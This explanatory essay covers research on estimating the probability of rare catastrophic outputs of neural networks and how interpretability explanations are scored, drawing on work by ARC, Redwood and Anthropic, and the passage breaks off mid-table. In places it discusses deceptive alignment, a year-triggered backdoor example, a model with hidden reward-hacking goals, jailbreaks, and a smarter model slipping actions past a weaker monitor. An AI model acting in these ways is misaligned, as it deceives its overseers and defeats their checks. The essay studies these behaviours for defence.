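# Explaining a neural network's typical behaviour and estimating the probability of its rare catastrophic outputs

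## Average scores, rare events and the limits of sampling

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the network does well on examples. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. Because no person chooses the weights, no one knows in advance how the finished network gets from an input to an output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out by describing the network's internal steps, and they usually judge a description by how well it reproduces what the network does on typical inputs. People who worry about the safety of these systems also care about outputs that might occur only once in a billion uses but are so harmful that one occurrence would be too many. If researchers have explained a network well on the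 inputs it ordinarily receives, what can they conclude about these rare outputs?

Much of the work on this question comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021 to make future machine-learning systems serve human interests. Christiano later became technical lead at the US government's AI Safety Institute and its successor, then returned to ARC as executive director in 2026.

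### From an average to a probability

Training computes a loss for each example, which is larger the worse the network did, and changes the weights to lower the mean loss. For a language model, the loss on a word is typically the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. Rare inputs hardly affect the mean. Suppose the usual loss is 2, but on one input in a billion it is 20. The mean rises by 18 × 10⁻⁹, or about 0.00000002, which is too small to see on a chart of training progress. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* starts from the problem that training for average performance can leave the probability of rare, very harmful events more or less uncontrolled.

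The tail of a distribution holds its rarest outcomes. Here it consists of the rare inputs, or the rare samples of a model's output, that lead to harm. Dorman and Gillman (2026) point out in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that undesirable responses are often quite common in a freshly trained model, and that developers make them improbable through further training and guardrails. Success at this makes the remaining failures harder to measure, because they are mostly too rare for testers to count.

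To say exactly which probability is at issue takes three pieces of notation. Write $M$ for the model, treated as a function, so that $M(x)$ is its output on the input $x$. The input distribution $D$ is the specified probability distribution from which the inputs come, and every probability in what follows is relative to some $D$. The catastrophe detector $C$ is a function that labels an output 1 if it counts as catastrophic and 0 if it does not. The quantity is then

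$$p = \Pr_{x \sim D}[C(M(x)) = 1].$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the detector returns 1 on the model's output for an input drawn at random from $D$. Hilton (2025) notes in *Low probability estimation* that if the model picks its words with some randomness, the random draws can be treated as extra input alongside $D$. A one-in-a-billion event may therefore be an ordinary response to a very strange input or a very strange response to an ordinary input. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) isolates the second case by holding the input fixed.

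ARC gives the example of an AI engineering assistant that takes a project description and suggests an action. A detector flags any action that would cause large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. ARC reserves the word "catastrophic" for behaviour that must never occur in the real world, so destroying all life on Earth qualifies but a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian does not. The experiments so far are much simpler. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) gave language models of one, two and four layers strings of tokens (words or fragments of words), with each token drawn independently. In one of their input distributions, the strings look like long hexadecimal numbers. The "catastrophe" was that the model's top choice for the next token was one particular token that the experimenters had picked. This output is harmless,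 but they can check their estimates of its probability against the true value, which would be impossible for the doomsday device.

No one has a reliable detector for real catastrophic outputs. Wu and Hilton note that even a fuzzy property can be defined formally. For example, "the model wrote buggy code" might mean that GPT-4, when shown the code and asked about bugs, ends its answer with YES. ARC imagines a weaker, trusted AI system that inspects each proposed action, with plenty of time and the chance to ask questions, but concedes that a much smarter model might slip catastrophic actions past it. ARC has still focused on estimating $p$ for a given detector $C$, because it thinks this is more likely to fail than building a reliable detector. Any errors in $C$ will carry over into the estimate of $p$.

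### What a clean test record can show

The obvious way to estimate $p$ is naive sampling, which means drawing $N$ inputs from $D$, running the model on each, and dividing the number of hits (runs on which $C$ returns 1) by $N$. This requires no understanding of the model. The expected number of hits is $Np$, and when $p$ is small, the estimate's typical relative error is about $1/\sqrt{Np}$, or about 10% for 100 expected hits.

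Sampling runs into trouble when $p$ falls below $1/N$. Wu and Hilton gave each of their methods a budget of 2¹⁶ = 65,536 runs of the model and tested them on events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. For an event with probability 10⁻⁹, the expected number of hits is 65,536 × 10⁻⁹, or about 0.00007, so a tester would have to repeat all 65,536 runs some 15,000 times to expect a single hit. A tester who got one hit in 65,536 runs would estimate the probability as 1/65,536, which is about 15,000 times too high, and a tester who got none would estimate zero. The estimate would almost always be zero for probabilities of 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻²⁰ as well, although they differ by a factor of ten billion.

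A sample with no hits still gives an upper limit on the probability of a hit, though a weak one. If each run independently has probability $p$ of a hit, the chance of no hits in $N$ runs is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives $p \approx 3/N$, because the natural logarithm of 20 is very nearly 3. Any larger $p$ would have produced at least one hit more than 95% of the time, so a tester who sees none can say with 95% confidence that $p$ is below about $3/N$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 65,536 runs with no hits, the limit is about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 22,000, which is still far above one in a billion.

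A developer with enough computing power can run far more than 65,536 tests, but the upper limit they place on the probability of failure falls only in proportion to the number of runs. Lowering it to 10⁻⁹ takes three billion runs without a failure. Wu and Hilton made about 4.3 billion runs for each model and input distribution to establish the true probabilities, which was feasible because the models were tiny. Even then, an event of probability 10⁻⁹ should occur only about four times, so the estimate of its probability is uncertain by roughly half its value. Sampling on this scale is much harder for a system that carries out long tasks, where one run may take minutes or hours. However many runs a developer can make, some probabilities will be too small to estimate this way.

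The shortage of bad outputs also hampers more sophisticated methods. One could train a second model to recognise when the first is heading for a bad output, but that requires examples, and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* notes that ordinary running supplies only about one for every $1/p$ attempts. Another option is adversarial training, in which a red team searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and the model is then trained on what the team finds. ARC suggests treating the red team's procedure as itself an input distribution. On that reading, a team that finds nothing in $N$ independent tries has shown that its own procedure succeeds less than about $3/N$ of the time, but it has shown little about users who will search with more resources or different ideas.

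### Why anyone would care about one in a billion

One reason is the volume of queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes models that people query billions of times a day. If we take the low end, one billion, and assume for now that everyday queries resemble draws from $D$, probabilities that looked identical in the test imply very different numbers of catastrophic outputs per day.

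| True probability per query | Expected hits in 65,536 test runs | Expected frequency at a billion queries a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.66 | 10,000 a day |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.00007 | one a day |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.000007 | one every ten days |
| 10⁻²⁰ | less than 10⁻¹⁵ | one in about 270 million years |

A developer whose tests found no failures cannot tell the last two rows apart. The difference between them is critical for an event that must never happen, but it hardly matters for most failures. A rude reply every ten days is tolerable, and the argument from volume applies only to outputs as bad as those $C$ is supposed to catch.

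The assumption that everyday queries resemble draws from $D$ is also doubtful. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes two ways in which inputs can shift so that a rare failure becomes common. Users may write "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. The shift may also be unintended, as when a model has learned a goal that matches the developer's on the training inputs but differs from it on new ones (goal misgeneralization). In both cases, a small probability of failure under the test distribution is little reassurance by itself, though knowing that it is above zero would be a useful warning.

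The hardest case is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well while it believes it is in training or under test but intends to behave otherwise later. Its good record is then evidence that it can recognise tests, and more tests of the same kind tell us little about how it will behave later.

Hilton gives the toy example of a model that checks, on every input, whether the year is 2032 yet, and behaves perfectly if it is not but very differently if it is. Testers could feed it newspaper articles with altered dates, but a capable model may notice that the articles are inconsistent. They might instead be able to construct a broader distribution by randomising the details they cannot get right, such as the name of the president, so that it includes some convincing articles. The chance of sampling one could be tiny, but testers with a way to estimate tiny probabilities would not need to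 sample one.

ARC argues that even a crude estimate of $p$ could be useful. It expects a deceptive model to occasionally mistake a test for a real situation and act catastrophically. A benign model has no such plan, and ARC considers catastrophic actions too complicated to happen by accident. The deceptive model should therefore have a noticeably higher $p$, however small both values are, and the estimate only has to separate the two. This seems right, but it depends heavily on the detector $C$. ARC acknowledges that if $C$ raises false alarms more often than deceptive models make this mistake, the two kinds of model will look alike.

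### Explanations, and four ways to learn about the tail

The discussion so far has assumed that testers can only run the model, without examining its internals. A mechanistic explanation is an account of the internal computation that produces a behaviour. It covers what the parts of the network respond to, how they combine, and why that yields the output. For example, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes a neuron, one of the simple units that make up a network, in an image-recognition model. The neuron fired for the faces of foxes and also for the fronts of cars, which looked arbitrary until Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, reinterpreted it as a detector of pointy objects. It also fires for cats' faces, but not for a dobermann's.

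An explanation like this accounts for what the neuron does on ordinary pictures. Researchers often score larger explanations on ordinary inputs too, by replacing parts of the network with what the explanation predicts for them and measuring how much of the network's performance remains. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, in the same article, doubts that this sort of understanding can ever guarantee a complete picture. He suggests that a pointy-object neuron could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. The example is a joke, but the worry is serious, because missing a combination that never arises on typical inputs does not lower an explanation's score on those inputs.

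Most interpretability researchers want explanations that a person can read. In the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, an explanation is a formal object that an algorithm takes as input to calculate quantities such as $p$. It may be as large and as unreadable as the network.

Researchers have roughly four views about how to learn what a network does in rare cases. In most interpretability work, they try to explain the network's typical behaviour, in the hope that a good enough account of the mechanism will also apply to rare inputs. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a second aim, which is to estimate the probability of a bad output from the weights and their structure, without having any input on which the model fails. Others would keep sampling but direct it towards bad outputs. They either draw from a different distribution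 and correct for the change or, as Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) do in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, devote more computation to partial outputs that seem to be leading to bad ones. The most demanding view requires a mathematical proof that the probability lies below a stated bound.

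## The case for explanations judged by typical behaviour

Researchers who explain a network's typical behaviour need a way to tell a correct explanation from a merely plausible one. They usually test an explanation by changing the network in ways that should preserve its behaviour if the explanation is correct. For example, scrambling the parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant to a behaviour should leave that behaviour intact, and the network should still work when a layer is replaced with a simple description of what it does.

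### How an explanation gets its score

Each layer of a network processing an input passes a list of numbers, called activations, to later layers. An experimenter can overwrite some of these numbers partway through a run and let the rest of the network continue. An "ablation" deletes the information in them by setting them to zero, to their average over many inputs, or to their values on an unrelated input. To test a description of the activations, the experimenter overwrites them with the values the description predicts.

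The experimenter then measures the loss and compares it with the loss of the intact network and the loss after ablating everything that the explanation should account for. The most common replacement score, called loss recovered, is

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{replaced}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{intact}}}.$$

A score of 1 means that the replacement did not increase the loss, and a score of 0 means that it was no better than ablation. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a typical procedure. The experimenters take 1,000 passages of 128 tokens and run the language model on them three times: once unchanged, once with the activations at one layer set to zero, and once with those activations replaced by an approximation. They average the loss over the tokens in each case and put the three averages into the formula.

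The score depends heavily on how badly the network does after the ablation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the intact loss of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, as 2.725 nats per token (nats are the units of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms). Replacing some activations with an approximation raised the loss by 0.089, to 2.814. If ablating those activations would have raised the loss to 10, the score is (10 − 2.814)/(10 − 2.725), or 98.8%. If ablation would have raised it only to 4, the same replacement scores 93.0%. In both cases, the replacement makes the model give the correct next token about 9% less probability on a typical prediction.

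The average in this example covers about 18,000 predictions, far too few to be likely to include a one-in-a-billion event.

### Causal scrubbing

In 2022 the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tried to turn this kind of test into a general algorithm in *Causal Scrubbing*. Researchers write their explanation as a diagram of simple steps and state which part of the network performs each step. The algorithm then works backwards from the output, replacing each part's activation with its activation on another input. It picks that input at random from those on which the part should produce an equivalent result if the explanation is correct. Parts that have no role in the explanation receive activations from arbitrary inputs. The researchers then compare the network's average performance after these swaps with its normal performance.

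Redwood illustrates this with a network that receives three numbers. According to the explanation, part A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, part B checks whether the second does, and part D checks whether at least one of those checks passed. Part C and the third number do nothing useful. When the network runs on 5, 6 and 7, the algorithm may replace A's activation with the one from 8, 0 and 4, because 8 also exceeds 3. It may take C's activation from any input. If the explanation is correct, the network should still answer well even though its parts are working from different inputs.

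Redwood tried the method on a small transformer trained to judge whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The researchers believed that some components checked whether the string began with an opening parenthesis and had equal numbers of opening and closing ones, while another checked that no parenthesis closed before it had opened. On a scale where 100% is the intact network's loss and 0% is the loss after shuffling the correct answers, two partial versions of this explanation scored 88% and 84%, and the full version scored 72%. The full version scored lower because a more specific explanation permits more swaps, using up to 51 different inputs in a single run, and each swap can expose an error.

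The test also helped the researchers improve an explanation. They studied induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text and now sees "A" predicts that "B" will follow. Their first explanation of how a two-layer model does this recovered only 35% of the performance. After they revised it to let information travel by several more routes, it recovered 86%.

It is much less clear how useful a score of 86% is. Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later said he had been wrong to think he knew what "loss explained" meant. He found it plausible that such incomplete explanations were good enough for safety work, but also that they were close to useless. Redwood gave up interpretability research a few months after this project, partly because of the poor scores, according to Shlegeris. He now thinks researchers should judge an explanation by whether it helps with a practical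 task, such as finding inputs that make the model fail.

### Circuits

Causal scrubbing tests an account of what each part of a network computes. Many researchers make the more modest claim that a small set of components and connections, called a circuit, accounts for most of the network's performance on a particular task. One much-studied task is completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the right answer is Mary.

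Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, score such circuits with a ratio of the same form as loss recovered. In place of the loss they use $m$, the margin by which the network prefers the right name to the name that would be right in an altered version of the sentence. The faithfulness of a circuit $\mathcal{C}$ in a network $\mathcal{N}$ is

$$f = \frac{m(\mathcal{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

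To calculate $m(\mathcal{C})$, Mueller and colleagues run the circuit on the real sentence and give every component outside it the activations from the altered sentence. The symbol $\varnothing$ is the network with every component ablated. The complete network always gets a perfect faithfulness score, so size has to count as well. They therefore measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* likewise applies statistical tests to six published circuits, including one for superfluous parts.

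Faithfulness scores are sensitive to how researchers ablate the network. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used quite the same method. The studies differed in whether they removed whole components or single connections, and in whether they substituted averages or activations from a different input. When Miller and colleagues varied these details on published circuits, changes that looked insignificant often altered the score a great deal. They concluded that a faithfulness score reflects the researchers' choices as well as the circuit.

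How researchers replace a component's activations matters particularly for rare inputs. Replacing them with their average over a set of similar sentences removes only the information that differs between the sentences and keeps what they share, such as their grammar. This helps isolate how the network chooses Mary over John, because it leaves the network's general processing of English intact. But the resulting circuit explains the choice only for sentences of this form, and an unusual input may well change something that all the test sentences shared. Researchers can also look for the input on which a circuit does worst, which is a much harsher test than its average performance.

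### Dictionaries and replacement models

Circuits describe one task at a time, so researchers have turned to sparse autoencoders to cover everything a language model does. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary. People can often recognise what these entries, called features, respond to, such as mentions of Texas. Researchers score the dictionary by splicing it into the model, so that later layers receive the rewritten activations instead of the originals.

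The largest dictionary in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) had 16 million features and was trained at OpenAI on one layer of GPT-4. Its loss recovered was 98.2%. Gao and colleagues did not trust this figure, because the baseline sets the layer's activations to zero, which raises the loss so much that even a poor dictionary recovers most of the difference.

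Gao and colleagues preferred to convert the loss into computing power. Language models reach a lower loss when developers train them with more computation, and the relationship is regular enough to estimate the computation from the loss. With the dictionary spliced in, GPT-4 had the loss of an ordinary model trained with 10% of the computation that OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-4. So the 1.8% of the loss that the dictionary failed to recover corresponds to the last 90% of that computation. Developers pay for that computation because it gives models more abilities, and a dictionary that loses those abilities may be missing some of the mechanisms that matter most for safety. These figures are for replacing a single layer.

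A high score may not even show that the features are the right ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained dictionaries with ones whose entries start out random and can change only slightly during training. The nearly random dictionaries had losses close to those of the trained ones, and sometimes lower. Mueller and colleagues found that the features of sparse autoencoders were no better than a model's raw neurons at locating the concepts involved in a task. *SAEBench* (2025) treats a good trade-off between accuracy and sparsity (using few features at a time) as necessary but not sufficient, which seems the right reading of these results.

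The AI company Anthropic has tried to replace much more of a model at once. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues trained a set of features to imitate all the parts of an 18-layer language model that process information at each word, and kept the parts that move information between words. With 10 million features, this replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. To make the test difficult, the researchers used only prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident, so agreement on ordinary text is presumably higher.

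Matching the top choice is still a weak test of how a model treats unlikely outputs. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found that a small part of a language model, mostly in its early layers, can reproduce the head of the output distribution (the most likely next tokens). A replacement model could match the original on all of these tokens and still give some dangerous token a probability of one in a million where the original gives it one in a billion. Neither the top choice nor the average loss would reveal the difference.

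When Ameisen and colleagues study a particular prompt, they add whatever correction is needed to make the replacement model's output identical to the original's. Because the correction guarantees this match, the match is not evidence that the explanation is correct. They then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influenced one another in producing the output, with the corrections included as uninterpretable "error nodes". They test the graph by suppressing or boosting features and checking whether the original model's response matches the graph's predictions. The predictions were reasonably good one layer further on, but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

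In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, using 30 million features. They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### Why begin with ordinary inputs

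These scores seem a weak basis for conclusions about one-in-a-billion events, but the best case for the approach does not depend on high scores.

A network has a limited number of parts, and it learned to use them on ordinary data, so a rare harmful output probably comes from parts that the network uses all the time. A model that explains how to make a weapon needs the same grammar, chemistry and habit of following instructions that it uses to help with homework. Lindsey and colleagues found a good deal of reuse in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The features that it uses to add two numbers were also active in quite different texts that required a sum. The model also had general features for harmful requests, which seem to have formed during its later training from features for particular kinds of harm.

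Lindsey and colleagues' most suggestive example is a model deliberately trained to exploit known biases in reward models, the systems that grade a language model's answers during training. They expected features representing these biases to become active only when a bias was relevant, but were surprised to find them active in every conversation between a user and the assistant. If hidden goals usually leave traces like this, researchers could find those goals in everyday conversations without triggering the bad behaviour. That would be a large advantage against deceptive alignment, where triggering the behaviour is the difficult part.

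It is only one model, however, and the researchers knew its goal before they looked. That goal was also relevant to almost every answer the model gave, unlike a plan that waits for a rare opportunity. Even if every part is familiar, the parts may combine in an unfamiliar way, as in Neel Nanda's joke about the pointy-object neuron and the socks.

Ordinary inputs also let researchers find out with little effort that an explanation is wrong. Redwood could raise the score of its account of induction from 35% to 86% because it could test every revision on data it already had. By contrast, Wu and Hilton's billions of runs would have produced only a handful of examples of their rarest events, which is not many for testing a theory.

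Experiments on a single prompt can be quick too. When given a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers "Austin". The attribution graph suggested that the model first works out that the state is Texas. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They report that where the method works, an experienced person can often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes. A method that cannot explain ordinary behaviour like this is unlikely to explain a rare catastrophic output, so even researchers who care only about rare outputs have a reason to try their methods on typical behaviour first.

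An incomplete explanation can also help testers decide where to look. By default, Claude 3.5 Haiku activates features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar names switch them off. This seems to cause some of its fabrications. Asked to name a paper by a particular author, the model invented one, apparently because recognising the author's name suppressed its default refusal. A tester who knew this could ask about obscure facts concerning well-known people, and would probably find fabrications much faster than by asking random questions. Fabrications are common enough to find without this help, so the example illustrates the strategy but does not show that it works for rare failures. Such a search can also confirm that a failure exists but cannot rule one out, because the explanation guiding it may omit the relevant mechanism.

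### Where its proponents expect it to fail

Ameisen and colleagues, who build such explanations, acknowledge that even if their features reproduced the model's activations with zero error on the training data, the features might have learned a fundamentally different function and could be badly wrong on other kinds of input. They hope that training on varied text and matching every layer, not just the final output, makes this less likely, but they do not claim to have ruled it out.

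They also give an example in which someone asked a model for a program that searches a computer for passwords, disguising the request with scrambled letters and erratic capitals. The model refused, but almost every node on the disguised words in the attribution graph was an error node, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. The model handled the strange input safely, and only the explanation failed. But disguised requests are one of the main ways users get round safeguards, and prompts that look unlike normal text are where one would most like to know why the model refused.

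Redwood acknowledges two limits of the causal scrubbing test itself. It can only swap activations between inputs in the dataset, so it cannot check predictions about types of input missing from the dataset. It also cannot separate two properties that always occur together in the data. If every angry message in the dataset is in capital letters, an explanation that mistakes a capital-letter detector for an anger detector will pass. The mistake would matter only for inputs such as a threat in lowercase or a cheerful message in capitals.

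Redwood describes a further problem that is more troubling for safety. Suppose a network uses a shortcut that is usually right, and has other components that suppress the shortcut when it does not apply. Researchers who test their explanation only on inputs where the shortcut applies can leave out the suppressing components without lowering its score. The score may even overstate how well the shortcut explains the behaviour. Safeguards plausibly work in a similar way, since they have to intervene only in unusual cases. An explanation that ignored them could score very well on typical inputs without showing when they would fail.

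### Interpretability as one layer among several

Many of these objections are much weaker if an explanation does not have to guarantee safety by itself. A developer can test a model's behaviour, monitor its outputs in use, and examine its internal mechanisms, in the hope that each method catches some problems that the others miss. Interpretability then does not have to give a complete picture. Examining the mechanisms is particularly useful if the main worry is deceptive alignment, because a model that behaves well in tests may still contain internal evidence of deception.

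A clean result is stronger evidence of safety when the method is more likely to find a problem that exists. Lindsey and colleagues think their present method would very likely miss the important computation, so they expect that finding nothing would be only modest evidence that a model is safe. If a developer initially gives a model a 10% chance of being dangerous, and an audit of its internals would expose a quarter of dangerous models and never raise a false alarm, a clean audit lowers that chance to about 7.7%. If the audit would expose nine in ten, the chance would fall to about 1.1%.

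Combining methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. If the developer examines the model's internals on the same ordinary inputs as the behavioural tests, and the dangerous mechanism is inactive on all of them, both methods will miss it. The audit also addresses only whether the model contains a dangerous mechanism. A developer who finds or suspects one may still need to know whether it will act once a year or once in a million years, and a replacement score doesn't help with that.

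## The case for estimating rare outputs from the network's weights

To work out how often a model will fail, ARC hopes to use an algorithm that takes $M$, $C$, $D$ and an explanation of how they work, and returns an estimate of $p$.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example of how an explanation could help. Suppose researchers who study $C$ find that it flags an output only when three conditions all hold, and they learn from studying $M$ and $D$ that the conditions are independent. If each condition holds for one input in a million, $p$ is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻¹⁸. Naive sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to produce one hit. Measuring the three conditions separately takes about a million runs each, or three million in total. These measurements would be rough, since a million runs produce only one hit per condition on average. With 100 million runs per condition, the estimate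 of $p$ would typically be within about 17% of the truth, and the total would still be about three billion times fewer runs than naive sampling needs.

The researchers have to use the explanation to establish that the three conditions are independent, because their samples could not show it. Suppose that when the first condition holds, the other two both hold one time in a thousand. Then $p$ is 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate. In three million runs, the researchers would see the first condition hold about three times, almost certainly without the other two, so they would notice nothing wrong.

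A person could follow an explanation with three conditions, but not the network-sized ones that ARC expects to need. In *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, Gabriel Wu (2025) argues that an explanation must be this big to account for everything the model can do. Wu sees an advantage in not requiring people to understand the explanation. Interpretability researchers usually assume that a network uses concepts people can recognise, which may not be true of future systems. But no one can check a network-sized explanation by reading it, so we have to rely on the algorithm that uses it.

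### Arguments that can be overturned

Researchers will rarely be able to prove that two parts of a network are independent. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, defend assuming it by default. If we can estimate two quantities $X$ and $Y$ but know nothing about how they are related, they propose that we use

$$\mathbb{E}[XY] = \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$$

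until someone finds a reason for a correlation. Any other answer would amount to guessing that the correlation is positive or that it is negative, with no reason to prefer either. A heuristic argument is a derivation that uses this presumption where a proof would have to establish the relationship.

Mathematicians often reason this way. Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, and no one has proved that there are infinitely many. A random number up to $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$. If we presume that $x$ and $x+2$ are prime independently, there should be about $N/(\ln N)^2$ pairs up to $N$, which grows without limit. The same reasoning predicts infinitely many primes $x$ for which $x+1$ is also prime, but the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. For twin primes, correcting for the known dependencies of this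 sort raises the estimate by only about 30%.

Christiano and colleagues stress that the probabilities in a heuristic argument account only for chance, not for the possibility that someone will later notice a new correlation. For example, the faulty argument about consecutive primes gives its conclusion a probability of 1.

Wu's example of counting completed Sudoku grids shows how much a missed correlation can distort an estimate. Each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine 3 × 3 boxes must contain every digit from 1 to 9. If we consider grids filled at random and treat these 27 requirements as independent, we estimate that there are 0.00003 valid grids. If we start with grids whose boxes are correct and treat only the row and column requirements as independent, we estimate about 15,000. The true number is about 7 × 10²¹.

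Much of the error comes from counting redundant requirements. A horizontal band of three correct boxes contains each digit exactly three times, so if two of its rows are correct, the third must be too. The same goes for columns in a vertical band. Dropping the six redundant requirements raises the estimate to about 3 × 10¹⁹. If we count exactly how often all the rows are correct, do the same for the columns, and assume independence only between these two events, we get 6.66 × 10²¹, which is within 1% of the true number. So a heuristic argument can be very accurate, but nothing in the earlier calculations showed that they were wrong by a factor of more than 10¹⁷. We can check a Sudoku estimate against the known answer, but we would have no known answer for the probability of a catastrophe.

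Christiano and colleagues want an algorithm that can carry out this kind of reasoning. A proof checker takes a statement and a purported proof, and accepts or rejects the proof. By contrast, their "heuristic estimator" would take a quantity and any number of heuristic arguments, even none, and always return a best guess. They list six properties it should have. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates, and repeating an argument should not change the estimate. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores a further requirement, that the estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties, and in 2025 Wu still treated a universal one as an aspiration. Wu also warns that cherry-picked arguments could lead such an estimator to a wrong answer.

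The approach also assumes that good arguments exist. ARC's "no-coincidence principle" holds that whenever a mathematical object behaves in a way that would be extremely unlikely by chance, there is some structural reason. Christiano and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory and judged they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of them, though they say not to take the figure too seriously. I would expect a high figure anyway, since mathematicians tend to publish conjectures they have some reason to believe. Solved problems are better evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) cites a heuristic argument for Fermat's last theorem that Erdős and Ulam gave in 1971, more than twenty years before Andrew Wiles proved it.

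### Passing a distribution through the network

To apply this reasoning to a network, ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* treats $M$ and $C$ as one large network whose final output is 0 or 1. ARC sends a probability distribution over all the inputs through this network, whereas testers would normally send one input at a time. Researchers choose a family of distributions to describe the activations at each layer, and a rule that turns the description of one layer into a description of the next. They start with $D$ and apply the rule until they reach the output, where the description gives a probability for the value 1.

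In the simplest useful version, the family consists of Gaussian distributions, which are bell curves in many dimensions. A mean for each neuron (the vector $\mu$) and a covariance for each pair of neurons (the matrix $\Sigma$) are enough to specify one. Each layer multiplies its activations by a matrix of weights $A$ and adds a vector $b$. This step turns one Gaussian exactly into another, with mean $A\mu + b$ and covariance $A\Sigma A^{T}$. The layer then applies a nonlinear function, commonly the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is no longer Gaussian, so the researchers replace it with the Gaussian closest to it in KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. This turns out to be the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance, so ARC calls the step moment matching. For one neuron with mean $\mu$ and standard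 deviation $\sigma$, the new mean is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(z)] = \mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma),$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ is the area under it to the left of a point. The covariances have no formula this simple, but a computer can calculate them numerically for one pair of neurons at a time. The whole procedure is covariance propagation.

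As an example of how this works, a very small network takes two independent inputs, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. It applies a ReLU to each and adds the results, and the detector returns 1 if the sum exceeds 4. After the ReLU, each neuron has mean 0.40 and variance 0.34, so the sum has mean 0.80 and variance 0.68. The threshold is 3.88 standard deviations above the mean. Approximating the sum as a bell curve gives a probability of 0.00005 of exceeding the threshold, but the true probability is 0.0024, about 45 times higher.

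The estimate is too low because the output of a ReLU is lopsided. It is exactly zero half the time and has a long tail of large values, whereas a bell curve is symmetrical. Cumulant propagation deals with this by keeping more information than means and covariances. Cumulants are statistics that measure how variables are related, written $\kappa$. The cumulant of one variable is its mean, and the cumulant of two is their covariance. For three variables, the definition is

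$$\mathbb{E}[XYZ] = \kappa(X)\kappa(Y)\kappa(Z) + \kappa(X)\kappa(Y,Z) + \kappa(Y)\kappa(X,Z) + \kappa(Z)\kappa(X,Y) + \kappa(X,Y,Z).$$

The right-hand side has one term for every way of dividing the three variables into groups. The last term, the third-order cumulant, is the part not determined by the means and covariances. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ are independent fair coin flips with values +1 and −1, and $Z$ is their product. Every mean and covariance is zero, so any two of the variables look unrelated, but $XYZ$ always equals 1. The third-order cumulant is therefore 1, and an algorithm that tracked only covariances would miss the relationship.

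Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) give a full version of the method for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the simple networks described above, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They choose a maximum order $K$ for the cumulants and start from those of the inputs. Passing cumulants through the weights is exact. For the nonlinear function, they substitute a polynomial that approximates it well for a Gaussian with the neuron's current mean and variance, then calculate the new cumulants from the old ones. Some cumulants involve the same neuron more than once, and these do not shrink as the network gets wider, so the method has to treat them more precisely than the rest. Finally, they read off the mean of the output. If the last step is a detector that returns 0 or 1, this mean is the estimate of $p$.

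In the example with two inputs, we can use the standard Edgeworth formula, which corrects a bell curve for higher cumulants.

| Cumulants used | Estimated probability that the sum exceeds 4 |
|---|---|
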